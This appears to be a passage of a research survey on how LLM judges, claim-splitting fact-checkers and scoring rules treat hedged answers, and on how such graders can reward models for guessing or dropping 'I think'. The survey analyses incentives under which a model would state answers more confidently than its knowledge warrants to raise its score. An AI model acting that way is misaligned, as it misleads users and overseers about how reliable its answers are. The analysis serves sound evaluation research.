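Other researchers have reused or adapted these instructions. *SealQA* (2025), a benchmark for models that search the web, keeps the original rule on hedges. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) tells its grader to ignore "linguistic cues" and to count even random guesses as attempts. *Cortex* (2026) uses a much shorter version without the sample answers, in which "not attempted" covers any answer that "says it does not know". Those instructions don't make clear how to grade "I think it was 1741, but I don't know for certain". If the grader marks it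 "not attempted", the model loses credit for a correct answer because it admitted doubt, although nobody intended this.

### Scorers that split a text into claims

A biography or a report contains dozens of claims, so a single grade for the whole text is not very informative. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) describes three methods, FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore, that instead use a language model to split the text into small claims and check each one. After splitting the text, SAFE rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone, drops irrelevant claims, and checks the rest with up to five rounds of Google searches. VeriScore leaves out opinions, metaphors and hypothetical statements before checking.

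The splitting step mainly determines what happens to a hedge. A splitter might turn "Euler, I think, moved to Berlin in 1741 at the invitation of Frederick II" into "Euler moved to Berlin in 1741" and "Frederick II invited Euler", dropping "I think". *CREDENCE* (2026), which proposes a different way of splitting, reports that FActScore-style splitting often weakens this kind of qualification. In one of its examples, a sentence reporting what people "said they thought" becomes a stronger statement of belief.

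*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) requires that if the original text is true, every claim extracted from it must also be true. Removing a hedge can break this rule. "Perhaps he moved in 1740" can be a fair report of the evidence even if he moved in 1741, but "He moved in 1740" would be false. In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) make a related criticism of FActScore, which counts mistakes made in splitting a text into claims against the model that wrote the text. They found that the score changes with the splitting method.

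A splitter could also keep the hedge or leave out the hedged claim. Suppose a biography makes seven unhedged claims, all true, and three hedged claims, of which two are true and one is false.

| Treatment of the three hedged claims | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|
| Remove the hedge and check the claim | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| Leave the claim out as unverifiable | 7 of 7 (100%) |
| Keep the hedge, find the claim inconclusive and count it as unsupported | 7 of 10 (70%) |

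Removing the hedge from a claim has the same effect as SimpleQA's rule. Leaving out the whole claim rewards hedging when the claim is false, because the claim no longer lowers the score. VeriScore could leave out hedged claims if its extractor treated "I think" as marking an opinion. However, *VERISCORE* (2024) aims to remove unverifiable content, and a search can verify a date whether or not the writer is sure of it.

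The last treatment penalizes hedges, and it could easily arise by accident. A checker that has to find evidence for "It is possible that Frederick II invited Euler" may find plenty of evidence about the invitation but none about the possibility. VeriScore has a separate label for inconclusive claims, but people who use its results may merge the labels. *DeepFact* (2026) combined "inconclusive" and "contradictory" into a single "unsupported" category to compare several scorers. These works leave open how often hedged claims end up in that category.

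### Monitors without a reference answer

A company that runs a chatbot usually has no reference answers for its users' questions. Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, assembled a toolkit of monitors that don't need reference answers. Most of these monitors ignore what a hedge means, but its wording can still affect the score.

One group of methods relies on repeated sampling, like the estimates of intrinsic confidence. Suppose a model answers the question about Euler ten times, always with 1741, and writes "I think" in five of the answers. The methods would score this as follows:

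- An exact-match check compares the texts word for word. If the first answer is plain, it matches only four of the other nine, for a confidence score of 0.44.
- A contradiction check asks a second model whether the answers conflict. They don't, so the score should be close to 1.
- A check based on semantic entropy groups answers that imply each other and measures how spread out the groups are. If the hedged and plain answers fall into one group, the score is 1. If they form two equal groups, it is $1 - \ln 2/\ln 10 = 0.70$.

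Testing would show whether the grouping model separates "He moved in 1741" from "I think he moved in 1741". If it does, a model that hedged in only some of its answers would look less reliable than one that never hedged, even though it gave the same date every time. Bouchard and Chauhan note that exact matching has the general weakness of penalizing differences in phrasing.

Another group uses the probabilities that the model assigned to the tokens (words or parts of words) in its answer. The simplest version multiplies these probabilities, so longer answers score lower than shorter ones with the same meaning. If "I think" adds two tokens with a probability of 0.8 each, it multiplies the score by 0.64, however accurate the model is about Euler. Taking a suitable average over the tokens removes most of this effect.

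Probes are small classifiers that use a model's internal activity to predict whether its answer is wrong. They can do this before the model has written anything, when a hedge can't directly influence the prediction. A hedge could influence a probe applied at the end of an answer, because the activity at that point also reflects the words the model has just written.

LLM judges can also work without a reference. In one of the toolkit's methods, the judge labels an answer incorrect (0 points), uncertain (0.5) or correct (1). "Uncertain" is meant to describe the judge's own view, but a judge could easily choose it because the answer sounds uncertain. This kind of monitor is the most susceptible to wording because it has no reference answer or other samples to compare with the answer.

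### EMBER: the same answers with hedges added

The most detailed test of how judges treat hedges is EMBER, which Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024) describe in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* They took the 20 most common hedges and 20 most common strengtheners from the earlier tests of nine 2023 models and had GPT-4o add them to existing answers without changing the content. People then checked the results and edited a few percent. The judges should therefore have given the same verdicts with or without the added hedges and strengtheners.

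The first part has 2,000 answers that GPT-4 and Microsoft's New Bing gave to factual questions. People had already graded these answers. Each judge saw the question, a reference answer and one version of the model's answer, and decided whether that version was correct. The table shows the share of GPT-4's answers that each judge accepted.

| Judge | Correct, plain | Correct, hedged | Wrong, plain | Wrong, hedged |
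|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 53.2% | 12.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 32.1% | 23.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% | 14.7% | 10.2% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% | 8.3% | 11.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% | 17.9% | 11.4% |

Four of the five judges accepted hedged answers less often than plain ones, whether the answers were right or wrong. The fifth, GPT-4-turbo, accepted hedged answers slightly more often in both cases. Unlike the four judges that penalized hedging, the Brier score treats a hedged error more leniently than a plain one.

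The size of the bias varied with the judge and the answers. Adding hedges to correct answers lowered their scores by 47.2 percentage points when Llama-3-8B was the judge and 19.0 when GPT-4o was. For New Bing's correct answers, the drops were 25.8 and 6.6 points. Larger judges were usually less biased, but GPT-4o was much more biased than the older GPT-4-turbo.

About a quarter of EMBER's hedges (25%) are close to refusals: "I cannot say for certain", "I cannot provide a definitive answer" and "I don't know". Another 7% are "seems unlikely", which can turn a claim into its opposite. A judge that rejected "I don't know, but it was Neil Young" might be treating it as an abstention. In principle, these four phrases could account for all of GPT-4o's loss on GPT-4's answers, but not all of Llama-3-8B's. Llama-3-8B changed its verdict from correct to incorrect on 47% of the answers, and only about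 32% contained one of the phrases.

The same phrases had little effect on human graders. Nine people, in three groups, graded 100 answers with access to the reference. Their verdicts agreed with the original labels 87.3% of the time for plain answers and 87.0% for hedged ones, a difference of one verdict out of 300. Each group saw a different version of the answers, so the test could miss a small bias, but it would probably have detected one as large as GPT-4o's.

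In the second part of EMBER, the judge has to pick the correct one of two responses to each of 823 instructions. When only the correct response was hedged, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 93.3% to 88.3%. Llama-3-8B's fell from 77.0% to 46.8%, so it chose the wrong response more often than the right one. When both responses were hedged, GPT-4o's accuracy was 93.1%. Such comparisons therefore penalize a model for hedging more than its rival.

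Adding a strengthener such as "I am certain" to the correct response, while leaving the wrong one plain, also lowered GPT-4o's accuracy, to 90.9%. The judges generally preferred plain statements to strengthened ones and strengthened ones to hedged ones. A model trained on their judgments would therefore learn to drop "I think" but not necessarily to add "definitely".

Lee and colleagues also compared two models on tasks where both responses, one or neither might be correct. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, GPT-4o beat GPT-3.5-turbo 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% of the time when GPT-4o's responses contained hedges. The same judge's accuracy on the correct-and-incorrect pairs fell less than half as much, from 88.5% to 72.0%. The drop was probably larger here because wording matters most when two responses are about equally good and the judge has little else to go on.

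Warning the judges that the markers might be deceptive reduced the bias, as did asking them to reason step by step. Neither removed it.

### Does the bias persist in newer judges?

The judges EMBER tested are now old, but EMBER remains a standard reference. *Grounded but Not Immune* (November 2026) cites only EMBER for the claim that judges penalize uncertainty markers. Two tests from 2026 are more current, although neither isolates hedging as well as EMBER does.

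Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, took pairs of responses that people had already ranked and had Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrite them so that the better response sounded less assertive and the worse one more so. The share of a judge's originally correct verdicts that became wrong was 5.9% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 9.0% for Kimi K2, 10.3% for o4-mini, 11.6% for DeepSeek-R1 and 35.3% for GPT-3.5-turbo.

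Models trained specifically as judges did worse. Auto-J changed 45.5% of its correct verdicts and Prometheus changed 68.4%. Both models are small, which may explain part of the difference. Still, a team that chose a specialized judge to save money could get far more bias than one that used a strong general model. The rates for the seven reward models tested, which score answers for use in training, ranged from 6.3% to 28.1%.

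The same share, calculated for EMBER's pairs in which the correct response was hedged and the wrong one strengthened, was about 21% for GPT-3.5-turbo and 4% for GPT-4o. GPT-3.5-turbo did worse on the newer test, so that test seems to be harder. The 2025 models are clearly more robust than GPT-3.5-turbo, but we can't tell from these figures whether they are more robust than GPT-4o.

The newer test may also understate the bias. Zhou, Huang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro judge the rewritten pairs and kept only the 351 out of 500 on which it still agreed with the human ranking. This removed pairs whose quality had changed, but it probably also removed some on which the wording alone would sway a strong judge.

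Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, tested more recent judges on 500 pairs from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. In each pair, the correct answer used phrases such as "It is possible that", and the wrong one used phrases such as "It is definitively established that". Claude Opus 4.6 chose the correct answer 99.0% of the time, Gemma 4 26B 92.8% and gpt-oss-120b 92.4%.

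Yin and colleagues did not test the judges on the unaltered pairs, so some of the errors may have nothing to do with wording. Wording misled Claude Opus 4.6 on at most 1% of the pairs and the other two judges on at most 8%. When the judges were warned about confident phrasing, the two weaker ones rose to about 96% accuracy, which suggests that wording caused a fair share of their errors. TruthfulQA also dates from 2022, so its answers may have been in the judges' training data, which would make the judges less likely to rely on tone.

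Both 2026 tests ask the judge to choose between two responses. Neither has it grade a single answer against a reference, which is how SimpleQA and many hallucination monitors work. GPT-4o did fairly well at choosing between responses in EMBER but failed at grading against a reference. A judge as strong as Claude Opus 4.6 seems unlikely to reject a fifth of correct answers because of a hedge, but that would have seemed unlikely of GPT-4o too before it was tested.

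Hedging seems to lower scores more when a question has no right answer. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues, 2025), seven models rated answers to job interview questions on a five-point scale. Hedged answers averaged 2.61, while confident answers with the same content averaged 3.28. The paper's headline figure of 25.6% matches the gap as a share of the hedged score, but the gap is only about 20% of the confident score. A hiring rubric can reasonably include communication style, so this is weak evidence about fact-checking. It is more relevant to judges that grade a chatbot's answers for overall quality.

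The judges' explanations would not have revealed the problem. In the sample that Kharchenko and colleagues read, the most common criticism was a lack of detail. The criticism applied to 60 of 66 hedged interviews and 53 of 66 confident ones. A developer who checked for bias by reading explanations might conclude that the answers needed more detail.

### Hallucination rates in system cards

Laboratories often publish hallucination rates in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. How these rates treat hedging depends on the grading instructions. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with 50 plain correct answers, 10 hedged correct ones, 20 plain errors, 10 hedged errors and 10 abstentions. SimpleQA's rule counts both plain and hedged errors, so the hallucination rate would be 30%. If only plain errors count, the rate is 20%. If the judge rejects every hedged answer, including the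 correct ones, it is 40%.

The choice of denominator can matter even more. In Haas and colleagues' results, Claude Opus 4 answered 16% of all questions incorrectly and GPT-5 answered 44% incorrectly. Of the questions each model attempted, both got about 46% wrong. A laboratory could truthfully report either that Claude Opus 4 hallucinates far less than GPT-5 or that the two hallucinate about equally often.

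OpenAI's general ranking of outcomes puts a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), three of them at OpenAI, call this ranking vague in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. It also has no separate place for hedged answers. To tell whether a model's low hallucination rate comes from knowledge, abstention or hedging, a reader needs the grading instructions and the counts for each kind of answer.

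### Deliberate penalties and accidental bias

None of the grading instructions described above tells a judge to deduct points from a correct answer for hedging. SimpleQA and the benchmarks that reuse its rule explicitly allow hedges, and *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* counts their absence as a fault. Benchmarks far more often deliberately give no credit for abstention, as Kalai and colleagues found in most popular benchmarks. That rule penalizes abstentions such as "I don't know" but not hedged answers such as "I think it was 1741".

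However, the graders in published research are not a representative sample. A company might tell its own judge to reward "clear, direct answers", which would penalize hedges without mentioning them. There seems to be no published count of how many commercial monitors or internal laboratory graders do this, so outsiders can't tell how common it is.

Accidental bias is better documented, and it is harder to notice because the instructions look neutral. It can come from a judge's preference for certain wording, a claim splitter that passes a hedge to a checker that can't verify it, or a similarity measure that scores "I think" as disagreement. A developer can test a monitor as EMBER did, by adding hedges to answers already known to be right or wrong and comparing the scores for each group separately. Averaging the two groups could hide the bias, because rejecting more hedged errors would make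 the monitor look more accurate.

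## When does a scoring rule make it pay to drop the hedge?

A judge that marks hedges down gives a model a reason to drop them only if a plain answer or no answer would score higher. Their scores depend on how the rule treats errors and abstentions. The best-known analysis of these incentives, by Kalai and colleagues, covers answering and abstaining, and simple arithmetic extends it to hedges.

### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

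Suppose a model assigns a 10% probability to Euler having moved to Berlin in 1741, and no higher probability to any other year. Under right-or-wrong grading, a correct answer scores 1 point and everything else scores 0. Answering "1741" therefore scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" scores 0, and guessing would still score higher on average if the probability were only 1%.

Kalai and colleagues prove that, for any question and any beliefs, some answer has a higher expected score than abstaining. The proof requires a grader that gives nothing to abstentions and full credit to at least one of a finite number of possible answers. Under any beliefs, at least one answer must then have a nonzero chance of being right. The proof doesn't depend on how the model works, so it also covers a model that searches the web, since guessing still has a higher expected score when the search finds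 nothing. The exceptions are questions for which "I don't know" is itself the correct answer, such as a bias test that asks which of two people planted a bomb and gives no evidence against either.

If the grader ignores hedges, "I think it was 1741" earns 0.1 points, the same as the plain answer. Right-or-wrong grading therefore gives a model no reason to keep or drop the hedge, but even a slight bias in the grader would break the tie.

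### How common is right-or-wrong grading?

Kalai and colleagues examined the mid-2025 versions of four influential leaderboards. Two of them, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, combine existing benchmarks, while SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam rank models on their own tasks. Together the four use ten different benchmarks, nine of which give no credit for "I don't know". Most of the nine compare an answer with a key. SWE-bench instead runs tests on a model's software patch, and it scores an admission of doubt the same as a failed patch.

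The tenth, WildBench, has an LLM judge rate replies to real users on a ten-point scale. A reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem gets 3 or 4, while a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6, so "I don't know" could score lower than a hallucination. This is an inference from the judge's instructions, and Kalai and colleagues did not measure how the judge applies them.

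Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and leaderboards have changed since. *AA Intelligence Index* (Raschka, 2026) lists the weights of the nine evaluations that make up the Intelligence Index, published by the company Artificial Analysis. In version 5.0, the share of factual questions a model answers correctly counts for 10% of the index, and a low hallucination rate on the same questions counts for 5%. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly.

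Even this small weight changes when guessing improves a model's score. A model that gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 8 wrong and abstains on 32 would gain about 0.07 index points by answering one more question correctly and lose about 0.13 by answering it incorrectly. Guessing would raise its expected index only if it were at least 63% sure of the answer. If accuracy were the only factual component, guessing would always raise its expected index.

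### Error penalties and the confidence threshold

The usual remedy for guessing is to subtract points for errors. Let a correct answer earn 1, an abstention 0 and an error $-L$. A model whose answer has probability $p$ of being correct should answer when

$$p - L(1-p) > 0, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > t = \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

With no penalty for errors, the threshold $t$ is zero, so any guess with a chance of being right raises the expected score. The threshold rises to 50% with a penalty of 1, 75% with a penalty of 3 and 90% with a penalty of 9. A grader can produce the same choices without negative scores by giving $t$ points for an abstention and none for an error. For example, if an abstention earns 0.75 points, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when confidence is above 75%.

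The idea is much older than language models. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) traces it to C. K. Chow's 1970 work on recognition systems that can reject an input. Some school and university entrance exams also use it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the same analysis, mentions India's engineering entrance exam and older versions of the American SAT. Unlike most exam candidates, language models usually aren't told the rule. For example, *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tests products that answer questions from a collection of documents. It subtracts 4 points for an error, which sets the threshold at 80%, but doesn't tell the products about the penalty.

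### Stating the rule in the question

Kalai and colleagues call a question that states its scoring rule an *open rubric* and one that doesn't a *closed rubric*. With a closed rubric, whether a cautious model outscores a bold one depends on how heavily the grader happens to penalize errors. With an open rubric, one model can do well under every rule by guessing when errors carry no penalty and abstaining when the penalty is high.

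They tested how the rule affects the case for a simple safeguard against hallucination. The model answers a question twice and then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first one. Otherwise, it abstains. The test used the full SimpleQA set and four frontier models from late 2025. Each cell in the table shows the score without the safeguard, followed by the score with it.

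| Model | No error penalty, rule not stated | Penalty of 1, rule not stated | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The first column is plain accuracy, and there the safeguard lowers every model's score. A team that judged its work by accuracy would reject it. With a penalty of 1 it raises every score. (The prompts expressed the penalty as its equivalent, half a point for abstaining.)

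The safeguard cut Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers from 28% of all questions to 9%, but also lowered its correct answers by 10 percentage points. If a correct answer earns one point, this change raises the score whenever the penalty for an error is more than about half a point.

The safeguard also helps in the middle column, where the models weren't told about the penalty. So the safeguard is worth adopting because of the penalty itself, rather than because the models are told about it. Telling them the rule mainly raises their scores without the safeguard. GPT-5's score, for example, rises from 0.05 to 0.18.

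Kalai and colleagues also report small gains when the model is told that errors carry no penalty, from 0.71 to 0.73 for Gemini 3 Pro. There is no reason to abstain under that rule, so they replaced the safeguard with a procedure in which the model picks the better of its two answers. These gains are therefore evidence that a second attempt helps, and they don't bear on whether caution does.

An open rubric can also reverse a ranking. Under a closed rubric, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% of the questions right and o4-mini got 20.6%, although GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors (20.8% against 76.8%). With an instruction in the question always to give a best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%. GPT-5-mini's lower score under the closed rubric was therefore due to abstaining rather than to being less able to answer the questions.

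Accuracy and penalized scores still rank newer models differently. AA-Omniscience, the factual test in the Intelligence Index, calculates a net score by subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of correct ones, which amounts to a penalty of 1. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, updated in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy at 68%, but Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score at 54, compared with Fable's 46. The published figures imply that Fable got about 22% of the questions wrong, while Gemini got about 59% right and 5% wrong. With a penalty of 3, the same answers would score about 45 for Gemini and 2 for Fable.

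Fable might have abstained more if the instructions had stated a penalty of 3. According to *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), the test's instructions tell the model that it should answer only if it is confident and that abstaining is better than a wrong answer, but they don't state a threshold. When the test first appeared in 2025, a model that abstained on every question would have ranked fourth of 36.

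### Adding a hedge to the choices

Kalai and colleagues sort responses into correct, incorrect and abstaining, and leave phrases such as "I would guess" to future work. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, recommends partial credit for appropriate expressions of uncertainty. It doesn't specify how much credit to give, or how to treat a hedged answer that turns out to be right.

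An invented scoring rule shows why these details matter. A correct answer earns 1, silence earns 0, a plain error costs 3 and a hedged error costs 1.5. Each hedge also costs $h$, whether the answer is right or wrong, to represent a monitor that dislikes hedging. For a model with probability $p$ of being correct, the expected scores are

$$\text{plain} = 4p - 3, \qquad \text{hedged} = 2.5p - 1.5 - h, \qquad \text{silent} = 0.$$

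Hedging beats silence when $p$ is above $0.6 + 0.4h$, and a plain answer beats hedging when $p$ is above $1 - \tfrac{2}{3}h$. The best response therefore depends on the model's confidence and on the cost of a hedge:

| Cost of each hedge ($h$) | Stay silent | Hedge | Answer plainly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | below 0.60 | 0.60 to 1 | never better than hedging |
| 0.15 | below 0.66 | 0.66 to 0.90 | above 0.90 |
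| 0.30 | below 0.72 | 0.72 to 0.80 | above 0.80 |
| 0.375 or more | below 0.75 | never | above 0.75 |

Consider a model that is 70% sure the answer is 1741. Without a penalty for hedging, "I think it was 1741" scores 0.25 on average and is the best response. With a penalty of $h = 0.3$, it scores −0.05, so the model does better to say nothing. A model that is 85% sure also does best to hedge when there is no penalty. With $h = 0.3$, its hedged answer scores 0.325 on average and its plain answer scores 0.40, so it should drop the hedge.

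A penalty on hedging therefore makes the first model stop answering and the second sound surer than it is. The worry behind the title question is about the second model. The first doesn't mislead anyone, but its user no longer gets an answer that was probably right. A hallucination rate would not reveal that loss, and might even improve because of it.

The top row has the opposite problem. When hedging carries no penalty and halves the penalty for an error, a model scores better by hedging unless it is completely certain. At 99% confidence, a hedged answer scores 0.975 and a plain one 0.96. Such a model would put "I think" before nearly everything it said, and readers would learn nothing from the phrase. A small penalty for hedging prevents this. With $h = 0.15$, the model hedges between 66% and 90% confidence and answers plainly above that, which is roughly how a careful person talks.

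So a penalty on hedges isn't harmful in itself. What matters is its size relative to the discount on hedged errors. If a plain error costs $L$ and a hedged one costs $M$, there is some confidence at which hedging is the best response only when

$$h < \frac{L-M}{1+L}.$$

In the example, the right-hand side is $1.5/4 = 0.375$. With a plain-error penalty of 3, hedging can improve the expected score only if the discount is more than four times the charge.

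### When there is no discount

Many graders, including SimpleQA's, count a hedged error as a full error. Then $L = M$, the right-hand side is zero, and any penalty $h$ for hedging makes a hedged answer score worse than a plain one. The difference is exactly $h$ at every level of confidence, so a model that is 20% sure has as much reason to drop the hedge as one that is 95% sure.

A model that drops the hedge can either abstain or answer plainly, and the better choice depends on whether it may abstain and how abstaining is scored. If errors carry a penalty of 3 and abstaining carries none, a model that is 70% sure scores better on average by abstaining. If the product requires an answer, or if abstaining scores no better than an error, the model scores best by answering plainly, however unsure it is. Right-or-wrong grading combined with even a slight bias against hedges creates this incentive.

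Adding an error penalty to a biased judge doesn't solve the problem and can make hedging even less rewarding. In the EMBER test, which added hedges to existing answers, GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of GPT-4's correct answers when they were plain and 73.7% when they were hedged. If a developer used that judge, giving 1 point for each accepted answer and subtracting 3 for each rejected one, a hedged answer that was certain to be correct would score $0.737 - 3 \times 0.263$, or about −0.05. Silence would score 0, so a hedged answer would always do worse than silence. A plain answer would do better than silence when the model's confidence was above roughly 76%, given that GPT-4o also accepted 17.9% of the plain wrong answers. GPT-4o is no longer a current judge, but under this penalty the result for hedged answers holds for any judge that rejects more than a quarter of the correct ones.

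### Rules that reward stating one's true confidence

The invented rule has only one kind of hedge. If a model can state any confidence from 0 to 1, a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score makes its true confidence the best thing to state. Suppose an answer has probability $p$ of being correct and the model states confidence $c$. Its average penalty is

$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 = p(1-p) + (c-p)^2.$$

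The first term on the right depends only on how likely the answer is to be correct. The second is the squared gap between the stated confidence and that probability, and it is zero only when the two are equal. At $p = 0.7$, the average penalty is 0.21 for stating 0.7, about 0.29 for stating 0.99, and 0.25 for stating 0.5, so the rule penalizes too much doubt as well as too much confidence.

The incentive to state confidence accurately is weak when the error is small. A model that is right 70% of the time and states 0.7 would add only 0.01 to its average penalty by stating 0.8 instead. Its average penalty would fall by 0.05 if it learned enough to be right 80% of the time and stated 0.8.

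Not every rule that uses confidence is proper. *VB* (2026) tests whether models can work out what is visible in an image. A correct answer scores the stated confidence, and a wrong answer scores zero whatever the stated confidence. *VB* uses this rule so that models cannot collect points for wrong answers given with low confidence. But an answer with probability $p$ of being correct and stated confidence $c$ earns $pc$ on average, which is highest at $c = 1$ whatever $p$ is. Expressing any doubt about an answer therefore lowers its expected score. Abstaining earns 0.25, so a model that is 30% sure earns an average of 0.09 if it is honest, 0.25 if it abstains and 0.30 if it claims certainty.

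Error penalties and proper scoring rules are closely related. As Moon notes, threshold rules are the building blocks of proper ones. To see this, take the version in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), where a correct answer earns $1-t$, an error costs $t$ and abstaining earns 0. Answering pays when $p$ is above $t$, as before. Now let a model state one confidence $c$, and apply the rule at every threshold from 0 to 1, counting the model as answering wherever $c$ is above $t$. Its average score is

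$$\int_0^c (1-t)\,dt = \tfrac12 - \tfrac12(1-c)^2 \ \text{ if correct}, \qquad -\int_0^c t\,dt = -\tfrac12 c^2 \ \text{ if wrong}.$$

This is half the usual point for a correct answer minus half the Brier penalty. A test that asked the same questions under many different error penalties would therefore reward honest confidence, even if the model only answered or abstained.

To score words this way, a grader has to assign them numbers. Suppose it treats a plain answer as 95% confidence and "I think" as 70%. Under the Brier score, the hedge then adds about 0.09 to the penalty for a correct answer and takes about 0.41 off the penalty for a wrong one. Hedging therefore lowers the expected penalty when the chance of being correct is below 82.5%, halfway between the two numbers. The weakness of this method is that monitor designers have to choose the numbers, and the same phrase goes with very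 different accuracy from one set of questions to another.

### How closely must training follow the score?

This argument describes what a model should do to maximize its expected score. It depends on several assumptions about trained models, and whether they behave this way has to be tested.

The model's behavior has to reflect how likely it is to be right. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), which trains models to abstain, says the link between a penalty and a confidence threshold holds under "idealized assumptions", namely that the model has the true probability and follows the rule exactly. Models only partly meet the first condition, because their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones imperfectly. A model that is 90% sure of a wrong date will state it without a hedge under almost any of these rules, and changing how hedges are scored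 would not prevent that. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes of hallucination but don't separate them empirically.

The second condition, that the model follows the rule, can fail even when the rule is in the prompt. In the SimpleQA study, all four frontier models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not enough. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, they scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have scored higher by never answering. Moon ran a similar test on 12 versions of four small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point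 with that line in the prompt, and slightly lowered it without the line.

Moon then told the models how likely their answer was to be correct, so they only had to compare that probability with the threshold. They still barely responded to the threshold, so not knowing their own accuracy can't be the whole explanation. The wording of the instruction affected these models far more than the stakes did.

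Reinforcement learning makes higher-scoring responses more frequent, whether or not the model understands the scoring rule or sees it in the prompt. Poor results from stating a rule in the prompt are therefore only weak evidence about what a reward would do over thousands of training examples.

Reinforcement also works only on responses the model already produces. A smaller penalty for hedged errors therefore has no effect if the model never hedges, whereas a penalty for hedging applies every time it does. In practice, it may be easier to train hedges away than to train them back in.

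The effect also depends on how developers use the score. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers in effect optimize benchmark scores throughout development, when they choose data, architectures and algorithms as well as when they train. This is plausible, but they don't measure it. If developers use a score only to choose between two versions of a model, the many other differences between the versions could easily outweigh a small penalty for hedging.

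## What does training on human preferences do to confidence?

A hallucination monitor is rarely the only thing that scores a model's answers during training. Most chatbots also go through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, developers fit a reward model to those choices, and training adjusts the language model to produce answers with high reward model scores. If RLHF already discourages hedging, a developer could wrongly blame the monitor for a model that sounds too sure.

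RLHF can change confidence in two ways. It can change the probabilities of the model's possible answers, so that nine of ten samples, instead of six, give 1741 as the year Euler moved. It can also change the wording, so that "I think he moved in 1741" becomes "He moved in 1741". Either change can happen without the other.

### Why rewards concentrate probability

A language model starts as a base model, which has only learned to predict the next word in a large body of text. This pretraining penalizes the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. Suppose that there are two possible answers to each question of a certain kind, and the one the model favors is right 60% of the time. If the model gives the favored answer a probability of $q$, its average penalty is

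$$-0.6\ln q - 0.4\ln(1-q),$$

which is lowest at $q = 0.6$. Like the Brier score, this is a proper scoring rule, so pretraining pushes the model's probabilities toward its true accuracy.

Rewarding right answers doesn't encourage a model to match its probabilities to how often each answer is right. A model might choose between two answers, one right 60% of the time and the other 40%, and give the first with probability $q$. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one 0, the model earns $0.6q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2q$ on average, which is highest at $q = 1$. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) explain in *Just Ask for Calibration* that reinforcement learning encourages a model to put its probability on the most preferred answers instead of matching how often each possible answer occurs.

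RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, so the probabilities don't go all the way to 1. If $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $r$ the reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty, the best the trained model can do is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Suppose the starting model gives 1741 a probability of 0.6 and 1740 a probability of 0.4, and the reward model has no further information, so it scores the two answers 0.6 and 0.4. With $\beta = 0.1$, training raises the odds for 1741 from 1.5 to $1.5 \times e^2 \approx 11$, a probability of 92%. Over many such questions, the favored answer would still be right only 60% of the time.

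*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument about pretraining from single words to the meaning of whole answers. A base model that was 70% confident on questions it got right 60% of the time could reduce its penalty just by lowering that confidence, and pretraining would probably make such an easy improvement. Parts of this argument are still conjecture. It shows only that there is no reason to expect RLHF to preserve calibration, not that RLHF must damage it.

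### Calibration before and after post-training

The early measurements fit this account. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that a model trained with RLHF looked very miscalibrated, but that using a temperature of 2.5 on every test largely fixed this. The temperature divides the logarithms of the model's probabilities, which brings the probabilities closer together. In the example above, it would turn odds of 11 into odds of about 2.6, or 72%, and 1741 would still be the favored answer. Much of the information about the model's uncertainty had therefore survived the training. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive training might do damage that a temperature can't repair.

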